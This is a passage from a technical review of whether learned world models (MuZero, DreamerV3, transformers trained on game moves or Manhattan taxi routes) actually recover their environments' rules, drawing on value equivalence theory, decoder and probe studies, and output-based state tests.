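Later observations influence the loss indirectly, because the search that produced π_{t+5} started from the real position at time t+5. To match π_{t+5} after five imagined moves, the latent state has to retain whatever facts that policy depends on. In chess, the policy depends on most of the board, which is the best reason to expect MuZero's latent states to contain much of it.

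The table shows what this training asks of the model for each of the five parts of an environment's rules.

| Part of the rules | What training asks of the model |
|---|---|
| Starting state | Nothing, since h encodes the real one |
| Legal actions | Low probability for actions that the search rarely or never chooses |
| Transition | Only that later rewards, values and policies come out right |
| Reward | Each reward in Atari, only the final result in board games |
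| Ending | The same value at every step after the end |

Legal moves are particularly hard to recover from MuZero, because even a perfectly trained policy might not reveal them. The environment tells MuZero which moves are legal in the real position, but inside the tree the search can consider any move. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that this works because the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games. But terrible legal moves hardly ever occur in those games either, so training pushes the probabilities of both illegal and bad moves towards zero. Othello-GPT, by contrast, was trained on random games, which rewarded it for giving every legal move the same probability.

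### A lamp that the model can leave out

Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, left and right, with one lamp that is on or off. Its two actions are crossing to the other room and toggling the lamp. It earns one point only when it enters the right-hand room. The real environment has four states, because the agent can be in either room with the lamp on or off.

Now take a model with only two states, left and right, in which toggling does nothing. Starting in the left-hand room with the lamp off, the two compare as follows:

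| Action | Real state afterwards | Real reward | Model's state | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle | Left, on | 0 | Left | 0 |
| Cross | Right, on | 1 | Right | 1 |
| Toggle | Right, off | 0 | Right | 0 |
| Cross | Left, off | 0 | Left | 0 |
| Cross | Right, off | 1 | Right | 1 |

The two-state model's predictions are right for every sequence of actions, because the reward depends only on the room and toggling never changes the room. Planning with this model also gives the best behaviour, crossing every time. MuZero's loss is the same for this model, for one that tracks the lamp perfectly, and for one in which the lamp flickers at random. If training settles on the two-state model, the lamp's rule can't be recovered from it because the model doesn't contain that rule.

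A probe could still mislead a researcher here. The representation network receives an observation that includes the lamp, and it may encode the lamp's state in s⁰ even though nothing requires it to. The probe would then read the lamp correctly from s⁰, although the dynamics network has no rule for toggling it. To test for that rule, a researcher has to check whether the probe still reads the lamp correctly after the model has unrolled a toggle.

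If the reward is changed so that entering the right-hand room earns a point only when the lamp is on, the two-state model no longer predicts rewards correctly. An accurate model then has to track whether the lamp is on and how toggling changes it. In general, a model that exactly predicts the rewards of every action sequence can merge two states only if each sequence earns the same rewards from both.

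By this standard, a model of chess or Othello must contain much of the position, because almost any piece or disc can affect the result under some continuation. But MuZero trains only on the continuations it plays, so how much of the environment its model must contain depends on which behaviour it has to predict.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this dependence precise. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman update of v is

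(T_π v)(s) = E[ reward + γ v(next state) ]

where the agent picks its action using π. It gives the value of s if v is the value of whatever comes next. Replacing the real rewards and transitions with a model's gives the model's own update, T̃_π. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

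The larger the sets of policies and functions, the fewer models qualify. With all policies and all functions, only the true model does. In a finite environment with known rewards, one suitably different policy per action and one linearly independent function per state are enough to identify it. In the lamp world, this takes two policies and four functions. At least one of the functions would have to give different numbers to lamp-on and lamp-off, and the reward never supplies such a function.

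MuZero learns about value functions, which are a small subset of all possible functions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore studied models that give every policy in a set its correct value. More than one model can qualify, even when the set contains all policies. In a four-room grid world, they sampled a model that made many diagonal moves, which the real environment forbids. The model still gave every policy its correct value because the errors in its transitions cancelled out.

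They also proved that if a state splits into two parts, and the values of the chosen policies depend only on the first part, the second part can behave in any way in the model. The lamp is an example of such a second part, as long as the policies ignore it. A policy such as "toggle if the lamp is off, cross if it is on" would make the lamp relevant, and a model in which toggling did nothing would give the wrong value for that policy. An agent trained only to enter the right-hand room has no reason to follow such a policy.

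These missing facts are harmless for planning. If a model gives the correct value for every deterministic policy, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. But MuZero's loss doesn't cover all of these policies. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, it puts an upper limit on the model's value error for a single policy, the one the agent is following. They then added a loss based on the values of the agent's past policies, which gave a small improvement on 57 Atari games.

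### How accurate MuZero's models are

The lamp example shows that a perfectly value-equivalent model can lack a rule. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found that MuZero's models aren't even value equivalent. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

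Their basic measurement compares two sums. They take a real state and a sequence of actions, add up the discounted rewards that the actions earn in the environment, and do the same with the rewards that the model predicts. The difference is the value prediction error. To evaluate a policy, they give the model the actions that the policy would choose in the real environment. (The two-state lamp model would score zero on this test for every policy, so a low error wouldn't prove that a model contains the rules.)

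The first test used the easiest case, the agent's own policy. Errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The agents unrolled the model for the same number of steps in training, so the errors don't come from using the model beyond its training horizon.

Then they tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. The model's error was larger on sequences the agent was less likely to take, in all three games and throughout training. They also used each model to evaluate the same agent's policies from different points in training, and models were most accurate for the policy from their own point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about later, better policies. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, possibly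 because five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

Finally, they tested whether someone could plan from scratch with the model. They gave every action the same prior and replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the search had to rely on the dynamics network.

| Game | Longest unroll in training | Longest unroll in this search | Search without the policy prior |
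|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 10 steps | 16 steps | Works partly, far worse than with the real rules |
| Lunar Lander | 10 steps | 128 steps | Fails completely |
| Breakout | 5 steps | 32 steps | Fails completely |

In the two games where the search failed, it unrolled the model much further than training did. In Cart Pole, where the search partly worked, it went only 1.6 times as far as training did. The experiment therefore shows that these models can't replace a simulator over many steps, but it doesn't show that their predictions for one or two steps are bad.

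With the policy prior restored, searching with the learned model beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than searching with the real rules did. In Breakout, searching with the learned model didn't beat the policy network. He and colleagues also found that in Cart Pole, the model's errors along the paths the search explored were smaller with the prior than without it. So the prior also helps MuZero by keeping the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

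The results from Go are more favourable. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave a trained MuZero up to ten seconds of search per move, about a hundred times as much as in training, and it played as well as AlphaZero did with a perfect simulator. The model is therefore probably not badly wrong about the lines of play that the search explores. But the search still used the prior and the value network, so the result is only weak evidence about moves that neither player would consider. In Atari, the benefit of extra search levelled off at around 100 simulations. Jinke He and colleagues did not test a board game, so their error curves may not apply to chess or Go.

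A description of the rules that fits the model's predictions during normal play could still be wrong elsewhere. Checking it would require testing it on unlikely actions too, and these are the actions most likely to show what a rule forbids.

### Randomness and extra training signals

All three games were deterministic. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a further problem that arises in random environments. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1, with equal probability. A correct model that samples its next state will disagree with the real outcome half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.5 is off by 0.5 every time, so its average squared error is 0.25. A loss like MuZero's would be lower for the second model, even though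 the state it predicts doesn't exist.

Voelcker and colleagues proved that this happens in general when the model is stochastic, because the loss includes the variance of the model's predictions. Drawing several samples and subtracting an estimate of that variance can correct the training. MuZero's original dynamics network is deterministic, so it doesn't have this bias. They also proved that a deterministic model can give correct one-step values in a random environment. This is convenient for planning but bad for rule recovery, since a model can have the right values without containing any of the environment's probabilities.

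Some newer agents train the model on more than rewards, values and policies. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes one that divides its latent state into slots for separate objects and adds a loss term for predicting the next state. A term like this could force a model to learn what toggling does, but only if the target records whether the lamp is on. If training has removed the lamp from the latent state used as the target, the model can predict that target perfectly without representing the lamp.

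### When costs reveal the whole state

Learning only from rewards doesn't always lose information. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, proved that a method similar to MuZero's recovers a usable model in a classic type of control problem. The state x, the control input u and the observation y are vectors that follow

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + noise

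y_t = C x_t + noise

and the cost at each step is a quadratic function of x and u. (A cost is a negative reward.) The learner starts without knowing A, B or C. It applies random inputs to the system and records one long run of observations and costs.

The method first learns a formula for the state by predicting the total cost over the next several steps from the recent history. It then learns how the state changes, either by predicting the next latent state directly or, as in MuZero, by predicting later costs. The method doesn't need the number of state variables in advance, because with enough data this can be determined from the fitted formula. The gap between the resulting controller's cost and the lowest possible cost shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the length of the run.

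The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The system is linear and stable, so the effect of a disturbance dies away.
- The inputs can move the state in every direction.
- The observations over several steps contain enough information to work out the state.
- The costs over several steps also depend on every part of the state.

The lamp fails the last condition because it never changes anything that the reward depends on. A variable can meet this condition without appearing in the reward directly. For example, if the reward depends only on a cart's position, the cart's speed still counts because it changes the next position.

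Even when all the conditions hold, the method recovers the state only up to a rotation. In suitable coordinates, the predicted cost is the squared length of the latent vector. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have squared length 25, and applying the same rotation to every latent state leaves all the costs unchanged. A researcher can therefore get a correct model whose individual latent coordinates don't correspond to position or speed, much like those of a transformer's rotated residual stream.

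Rotation causes a more serious problem if the model learns only from costs one step ahead. It might encode the current state in one set of coordinates and predict the next state in another. Each cost prediction would be right, but the dynamics network couldn't use its own output as its next input. Tian and colleagues correct this by aligning the two sets of coordinates, while MuZero avoids the problem by training on several unrolled steps.

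These results show that predicting costs can be enough in principle, but not that MuZero meets their conditions in chess or Atari, where the dynamics aren't linear and the agent explores mostly by following its own policy rather than acting at random.

### When values determine the transitions

A second positive result concerns agents with no dynamics network. Many agents learn only Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and then following the agent's policy. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) asked when someone could work out the transition function from these values.

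Q-values for a single ordinary goal often can't determine where each action leads. For example, suppose the robot is in the centre of the three-by-three grid and the charger is in the top-right corner. With γ = 0.9, moving up and moving right are both worth 0.9, because either one leaves the robot one move from the charger. The Q-values show that both moves are good, but not which square each leads to.

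More goals give more information. For each goal g, the Q-values satisfy

Q(s, a, g) = Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · M(s′, g), where M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)

M(s′, g) is how much arriving in state s′ is worth for goal g. The reward r, the value V and the Q-values are known, so only the transition probabilities P are unknown.

In a deterministic environment, each action leads to one state, so the next state is the one whose M matches the Q-value. This works with a single goal if no two states have the same M. Suppose γ = 0 and the rewards for arriving in the lamp world's four states are 0 (left, off), 0.1 (left, on), 1 (right, off) and 1.3 (right, on). If toggling in the left-hand room with the lamp off has a Q-value of 0.1, it must turn the lamp on. Under the original reward, this method fails because each room has the same M whether the lamp is on or off.

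Letcher and colleagues proved that in a finite deterministic environment, almost every reward function distinguishes all the states. In theory, adding a small random reward to each state is therefore enough to tell them apart. In practice, the differences in Q-values between states mustn't be too small, because in the worst case every method fails once the error in the Q-values reaches half the gap between the two most similar states.

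In a random environment, each state and action has a list of unknown probabilities, and each goal provides one equation. Recovering the probabilities in general takes as many goals as there are states, though fewer are enough if each action can lead to only a few states. Using one goal with many policies and discount factors is not enough in general.

In practice, P-learning extracts the transitions by starting with a guess and adjusting it until it agrees with the agent's fixed Q-values. It needed 1, 4 and 20 goals to recover the transitions almost perfectly in three increasingly random versions of a four-room grid. It also did well in continuous environments where the theory would require far more goals. For agents trained to reach four positions in Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the recovered transitions had a normalised error of only 0.00012, although the Q-values had an error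 of 0.57. Policies trained entirely inside the recovered model were nearly optimal for new goals, including reaching a target speed.

Agents that performed better also gave more accurate transitions (the rank correlation between return and error was −0.98), so the information seems to come from the agent. But another result suggests that the extraction method contributes too. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way up a hill, one agent was trained on position goals and another on speed goals. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. The agents might share the same mistakes, but a bias in the training setup or in P-learning would also explain the similarity.

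P-learning also needs a description of the states and rewards in advance, so it recovers the transition function but not what the state consists of. And it shows only what the Q-values imply, not what the network computes. A lookup table of exact Q-values would give the same transitions without simulating anything. The recovered rule can therefore be correct and usable without accurately describing how the agent works internally.

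MuZero is also far from the best case for this method, since it usually trains on a single reward that wasn't designed to distinguish states. With perfect play, every chess position is worth −1, 0 or 1, so values alone couldn't identify which position a move leads to.

Still, a network trained on reward can learn the rules that reward depends on. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent without a dynamics network in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Collecting a diamond there requires an iron pickaxe. They edited game states to add or remove the diamond and the pickaxe, and the network assigned the highest value to the state with both in 95.6% of cases. The equivalent test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, succeeded in 87.7% of cases, and the network valued a ripe plant above an unripe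 one in 99.3%. Random ordering would have given success rates of 25%, 25% and 50%.

These rules determine when a reward is available, so the network needs them to predict its returns. Naderi and colleagues also knew the rules in advance and chose their edits accordingly. The tests don't show whether the network represents what the world looks like after the agent has taken the diamond.

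## Decoding the future positions MuZero predicts

Researchers can train a decoder to turn the latent states that MuZero predicts into a board or a screen. In board games, the decoded positions stay close to the real ones for several moves. But in the most detailed study, the decoder was part of the agent's training, so the results show what MuZero can learn to represent and are weaker evidence about a MuZero trained without a decoder.

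### Comparing an imagined position with the real one

The test takes five steps:

1. Take a position from a recorded game and encode it: s⁰ = h(o_t).
2. Apply the dynamics network k times, using the actions that the agent really took next, to get s^k.
3. Decode s^k into a predicted observation.
4. Compare this with the real observation k steps later.
5. As a control, encode that real observation directly and decode the result.

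If the decoder gets a stone wrong in both step 3 and step 5, the dynamics network may not be the cause. An error only in step 3 suggests a problem with unrolling.

The decoded board should also be compared with a copy of the board from before the predicted moves. In Gomoku, players take turns adding stones to a 15-by-15 board. Five moves change only five of the 225 points, so copying the earlier board gets 97.8% of points right. On a 9-by-9 Go board, copying gets about 94% right if the five moves capture nothing. A low average error therefore doesn't show that the network has used the actions correctly.

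### Two paths through the latent space

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained small MuZero agents on Cart Pole and MountainCar, with latent states of only four or eight numbers. They plotted the latent states in three dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. In MountainCar, the encoded states formed a bent and stretched version of the real grid of positions and speeds.

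They then plotted one successful run twice, once by encoding every real observation and once by encoding only the first and unrolling the model for the rest. The two paths separated, and the unrolled states ended up in a different region of the latent space. This can happen because MuZero's loss compares only rewards, values and policies.

The unrolled states could still be accurate, since the network might represent the same information differently in encoded and unrolled states and learn to use both. De Vries and colleagues support this with an experiment in which MountainCar agents saw the real state only once every few steps and relied on unrolled states in between. All of the agents, including ordinary MuZero, still solved the task with one observation every ten steps, although training had unrolled the model for only three. Each version was run only once. A decoder trained only on encoded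 states may therefore fail on unrolled states that contain all the information it needs.

De Vries and colleagues tried two additions to the loss. A consistency term pulls each unrolled state towards the encoding of the real observation, and a decoder term trains the model to produce states that a decoder can turn back into observations. Both kept the paths closer together. They also sped up learning in MountainCar, but not in Cart Pole.

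### Decoding five games

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, used the same two additions to study larger games. They trained agents with the loss

L = MuZero's loss + λ_d × decoder loss + λ_c × consistency loss

where the decoder loss covers the current observation and each of the next five unrolled steps. The table gives the weights they chose and how well the agents played. In the board games, the scores are Elo ratings from 200 games against an agent without a decoder, whose rating they set at 1000. In the Atari games, they are average returns.

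| Game | λ_d | λ_c | Score with decoder | Score without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 1 | 0 | 1089 | 1000 |
| Gomoku | 1 | 0 | 1049 | 1000 |
| Breakout | 25 | 1 | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | 25 | 1 | 4529 | 3733 |
| Pong | 25 | 1 | 19.7 | 20.1 |

These agents used much smaller networks than the original MuZero, with two or three residual blocks instead of 16. They also ran far fewer simulations per move in training, either 16 or 18. A full-sized agent may therefore make larger or smaller errors.

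Guei and colleagues decoded states after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 unrolled steps. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few steps but were blurry by step 20. In the Atari games, errors appeared sooner and mostly affected small or moving things, such as the ball in Pong, the ghosts in Ms. Pacman, and the score display.

Guei and colleagues also unrolled whole games from the first position and plotted the decoded observations with PCA. In the board games, the path stayed close to the real one throughout. In Atari, it stayed close only if they restarted from a real observation five steps earlier, the number of steps used in training. They take the board game result as a sign that the dynamics network "effectively learns the game rules", but that claim is too strong, because a PCA plot shows only the largest patterns of variation, and a single misplaced stone would barely move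 a point on it.

The final agents did worse on positions from the beginning of their own training, when play was close to random. The decoder added blurry stones to boards and left out bricks in Breakout. These errors appeared even without unrolling, so they don't show that the dynamics network lacks a rule. But they make it harder to test the rules on unusual positions, where a general rule and a set of habits would differ most.

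The latent state can also encode an object that the decoder fails to draw. In Breakout, the decoder left out the ball even in the current frame, yet the agent averaged 359 points. An agent could hardly score that well without tracking the ball, and its policy's only input is the latent state. The ball covers so few pixels that omitting it adds little to the decoder's error, so a probe for the ball's coordinates would be a better test.

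### What the decoded positions show about each rule

**Transitions.** In Gomoku, a move adds one stone and changes nothing else, so the network can track the board by remembering the old stones and adding the new one. Go is a better test because surrounded stones are captured and leave the board. Guei and colleagues don't report accuracy on captures separately, and we can learn little about them from an average over all points. One example suggests that captures are difficult. When they trained Go agents with a decoder weight below 1, the decoder misplaced stones in a ko, a position in which two players could keep recapturing single stones forever if the rules didn't forbid it. A proper test would score just the points that a capture should empty.

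MuZero's search can consider illegal moves. Guei and colleagues decoded part of a Gomoku search tree and found a branch in which a player had placed a stone on an occupied point. The decoded board after that move was blurry, while the boards reached by legal moves were sharp.

Illegal moves never occur in the training games, so neither the network nor the decoder learned what should follow one. Blur appears after illegal moves, but also after 20 legal moves and in unfamiliar legal positions. It is therefore a sign of unfamiliarity rather than evidence that the network detected an illegal move, and would be an unreliable way to recover the legality rule.

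The policy is a better place to look for that rule. Researchers could unroll the model to many positions, total the probability that the policy gives to occupied points, and compare it with the total it gives to legal moves that are equally rare in the training games. If the two are about the same, the network has probably learned which moves are common rather than which are legal. Guei and colleagues did not make this comparison.

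MuZero has no output that marks the end of a game, so its search can continue past it. Guei and colleagues found that the share of states past the end in the search tree grows as the game nears its end and as the number of simulations increases. In one branch, White completes five in a row after Black has already won, and the predicted value still favours Black.

To see how long this lasted, they unrolled the model through 500 Gomoku games from the first move to the last, then for another 100 imagined moves. The predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end. Training had unrolled the model only five steps, so the network was not just repeating sequences of the training length.

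This shows that the model keeps track of who won, but not that it represents the game as finished. If Black is certain to win on the next move, the correct value is the same as if Black has already won. A network that kept any confident value unchanged would also pass this test. To look for the ending rule, researchers could train a probe to tell finished games from unfinished ones that one player is certain to win.

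In Pong, the error in predicted reward has regular spikes. Guei and colleagues attribute these to predicted points that don't line up in time with the real ones. The model may therefore be able to predict that someone is about to score, but not exactly when.

### How averaging hides errors

MuZero's search averages the values of the states it visits after a move, so errors in single states can cancel out. Suppose the correct value is 0.6 and the model predicts 0.8, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.5 for four states. Each prediction is off by at least 0.1, but their average, 0.6125, is off by only 0.0125.

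Guei and colleagues measured this effect by averaging the values of N successive unrolled states and comparing the result with the average for the real positions. In Go, the error was much lower with N = 15 or 30 than with N = 1. Gomoku was similar, with errors levelling off at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests that the errors are mostly in the same direction. Such errors do no harm if they are equal for every available action, because the ranking of the actions stays the same. Guei and colleagues followed only the actions actually taken, so they couldn't determine whether the errors were equal.

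They also argue theoretically that the search still finds the best move if the average error shrinks to zero. They assume this shrinkage based on their measurements, so the argument explains how MuZero could tolerate a poor model but doesn't prove that it always will. In practice, more search kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, made no difference in Pong, and made play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman after thousands of simulations.

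Averaging reduces the effect of illegal positions in the same way. If one visit in a hundred passes through an illegal position whose value is wrong by 0.5, the average changes by only 0.005. The search reduces the error in the value but doesn't correct the position, so strong play is poor evidence that the model follows the rules.

### Did the decoder create what it read?

The main objection to these results is that the decoder and the agent trained together. If the decoder's error could change the agent's networks, those networks may have learned to store a readable board because doing so reduced that error.

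Guei and colleagues describe a single joint loss and don't mention anything that would stop the decoder's gradients from reaching the rest of the agent. Their experiments also suggest that the gradients did reach it. With large decoder weights, sudden jumps in the decoder's loss damaged the agent's play, which shouldn't happen if the gradients updated only the decoder. Turning on the consistency term, which doesn't train the decoder directly, also made the decoded Breakout images much clearer, so the extra losses had changed the latent states.

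Their defence is that adding the decoder left playing strength roughly the same. *UniZero* (2024) similarly reports that a decoding loss had little effect on another MuZero-style agent's performance in Pong or in a memory task. But this doesn't answer the objection, because in the lamp world a decoder loss would force the model to track the lamp without changing how the agent plays.

Other studies show that such losses can change a model. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick and colleagues (2020) added a reconstruction loss to MuZero in five environments. They found that the loss left final performance mostly unchanged but made performance start improving sooner in four of them, and concluded that it made the model more faithful to the environment. Even a linear probe can change a world model when the two are trained together. In *Improving World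 Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025), joint training made the real variables easier to read from the model's hidden state and reduced the drift in its predictions.

The alternative is to freeze the agent before training the decoder. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, did this with EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns from about two hours of play. They trained one agent with a consistency loss and one without, froze both and fitted a decoder to each. Both decoders could reconstruct the current screen, but only the one fitted to the agent with the consistency loss produced recognisable images from the next five unrolled states.

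This is the best available evidence about a MuZero-style agent that nobody trained to be readable. It is discouraging, but it doesn't prove that the unrolled states lacked the information. Ye and colleagues describe fitting the decoder to encoded states, and they attribute its failure to a shift between encoded and unrolled states, so a decoder fitted to unrolled states might have worked. The agent without the consistency loss also played much worse, with less than half the average score across 26 games, so its model may have been unusually poor.

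A fairer test would combine the strengths of these studies:

1. Train an ordinary MuZero with its original loss until it plays well, then freeze it.
2. Unroll it from many positions, using both its usual actions and random legal ones, and save the latent state after each step.
3. Train a separate linear probe for each number of steps, splitting the data by game.
4. Also apply the probe for encoded states to the unrolled ones. If it fails where the separate probe succeeds, the facts are still there but in a different code.
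5. Repeat the test with a randomly initialised dynamics network as a baseline.
6. Score the facts that a rule should change, such as captured stones, and compare the result with copying the old board.

If the probes succeed, researchers could edit the unrolled states and check whether the predicted policy and value change to match, as they did with Othello-GPT.

### Agents trained to predict what they see

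The objection about joint training matters less for agents whose normal training includes reconstructing observations. DreamerV3, the best-known example, learns a latent model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined experience from that model. If reconstruction were enough to make a model learn the transition function, these agents' models should have learned it accurately.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this on three simple control tasks with frozen models. They compared DreamerV3 with TD-MPC2, which learns from rewards and values without reconstructing observations, and LeWM, which learns only to predict its own next latent state. Their measure, latent rollout consistency, is

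LRC(k) = 1 − Σ‖s^k − h(o_{t+k})‖² / Σ‖h(o_{t+k}) − average encoding‖²

The table shows results for Cart Pole. A score of 100% means that the unrolled states match the encoded ones exactly, and 0% means they do no better than always predicting the average. Velocity error is a nonlinear probe's error on encoded states, as a percentage of the error of a control trained on shuffled labels.

| Model | LRC after 10 steps, true state as input | LRC after 10 steps, images as input | Velocity error, true state | Velocity error, images |
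|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 0.7% | 10.2% |

DreamerV3 does better than TD-MPC2 from images, but its predictions still drift quickly. One reason is that a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the models the true velocities at the start, LRC after 10 steps rose to 80.8% for TD-MPC2 but fell to 37.9% for DreamerV3.

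High reward again did not imply a high LRC. A version of TD-MPC2 that received one image and the true velocities earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 TD-MPC2 earned from the true state, but its LRC after 30 steps was only 5%. LeWM had the best LRC from images but earned a reward of just 151. The test used random actions, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 had learned from their own play, so some of their errors may come from unfamiliar situations. LRC would also be unfair to an ordinary MuZero, because it counts a change of code as an error.

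The difference between reading the present and predicting the future is especially clear in Pong. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Xinyu Zhang (2026) used linear probes to read the ball's position from a frozen copy of DIAMOND, a model that predicts the next screen. The probes explained about 98% of the variation in the ball's position in Pong. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether their own copy of DIAMOND could replace the game. They froze it, trained a new policy entirely inside it and then had that policy play real Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. The new policy averaged −9.6, compared with 19.7 for the original agent.

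DreamerV3 fell from −5.5 to −20.9 in the same test, and the three other agents also did far worse. When Lu and colleagues watched the frozen models play, they saw balls disappear, reverse direction for no reason and bounce incorrectly off paddles. They then retrained the models on a fixed set of recorded games, with and without an extra penalty for errors in the part of the screen around the ball. The penalty raised the score of policies trained inside DreamerV3 from −19.2 to −13.4, and inside DIAMOND from −9.6 to −1.0. Ordinary reconstruction had probably given the ball too little weight, but the researchers could correct this only because they already knew the ball mattered.

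## Testing from outputs whether a model tracks the state

Reading a state out of a network requires choosing labels, a layer and a probe or decoder, and each choice can mislead. Tests that use only the network's predictions provide a check that doesn't depend on these choices. If a model tracks the state, two histories that lead to the same state should produce the same predictions, even if the histories look very different. Some models that do very well on probes have failed these tests, partly because of flaws in the tests.

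### Defining a state by what can follow it

Suppose a robot moves along a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, starting at 1. At each step it can move left, stay or move right, except that it can't go left from 1 or right from 5. These rules form a deterministic finite automaton, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of symbols (here the three moves), a transition function, a starting state and a set of accepting states. The five positions are the accepting states, and an illegal move leads to a sixth, non-accepting state that no later move can leave.

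Positions 2 and 3 allow the same three next moves, so looking one move ahead can't tell them apart. Looking two moves ahead can, because "left, left" is legal from 3 but not from 2. It is the only two-move sequence that separates them, but some longer ones do too, such as "right, right, right", which is legal from 2 but not from 3.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, builds a general definition of a state on this idea. Two sequences w and v are equivalent if no continuation separates them:

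w ≡ v when, for every continuation z, wz is legal if and only if vz is legal

"Right" and "right, stay" are equivalent, since both leave the robot at 2. By the theorem, a finite automaton can describe a set of legal sequences exactly when all possible sequences fall into finitely many groups of equivalent ones. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) explains that the smallest such automaton is unique. Each of its states corresponds to one group, so researchers can in principle find out which states a model distinguishes just by checking which continuations it allows.

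### Why legal predictions prove little

The usual output test checks whether a model's most probable next move is legal. On the line, a model that always predicts "stay" would score 100%, because staying is legal everywhere. It would also be sound by Balogh and Jelasity's definition, even though it has no information about where the robot is.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give a less trivial example. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh ignores the board, yet every move it predicts is legal in more than 99% of states.

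They also proved that if a model allows exactly the legal moves after every legal sequence, it also allows exactly the legal sequences of every length. But a model can be nearly perfect on single moves and still be unable to distinguish most states.

### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. A model assigns some probability to almost any continuation, so they count one as accepted if the model gives every move in it a probability above a threshold ε, usually 0.01. They then calculate three scores, each equal to 1 for a perfect model.

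**Compression precision** uses pairs of sequences that lead to the same state, such as "right, stay, stay" and "right, left, right", which both end at position 2. For each pair, the researchers sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after the first sequence. The pair passes if the model also accepts all 30 after the second sequence, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.

**Distinction precision** and **distinction recall** use two sequences that lead to different states. A continuation separates the sequences if it is legal after the first but not the second, and both metrics count only separating continuations that don't extend a shorter one. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct ones that the model finds.

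For example, compare a sequence that ends at position 3 with one that ends at 2, using continuations of up to two moves. Only "left, left" is legal from 3 but not from 2. Suppose the model accepts both "left, left" and "right, right" after the first sequence but neither after the second. Its recall is 1, but its precision is 0.5 because "right, right" is legal from both positions. The model that always predicts "stay" has perfect compression but a recall of 0, so both kinds of test are necessary.

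### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The main experiment in the 2024 paper used routes through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a starting intersection, a destination and a list of compass directions. The state is the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million possible states.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths between real taxi pickup and drop-off points, shortest paths with random traffic delays added, and random walks. They also trained a linear probe on each model's last layer to identify the current intersection.

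| Training routes | Top move legal | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

No model was perfect, so the legality figures of 1.00 are rounded up. The shortest-path model found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections, but it often treated two routes to the same intersection as if they led to different places. The random-walk model separated different states almost perfectly but failed half of the compression tests. It scored 100% on compression when Vafa and colleagues compared only single next moves, so its failures appear only in longer continuations.

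They then drew the map implied by each model's routes. Their program kept the real intersections and added a real street whenever the model made a legal turn. When the model made an illegal turn, the program added a false street, choosing the one that let the rest of the route continue for longest. The map from 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes had streets running in directions that contradicted their labels and crossing over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to valid routes, altering as many routes as the model got wrong. The map from these routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map".

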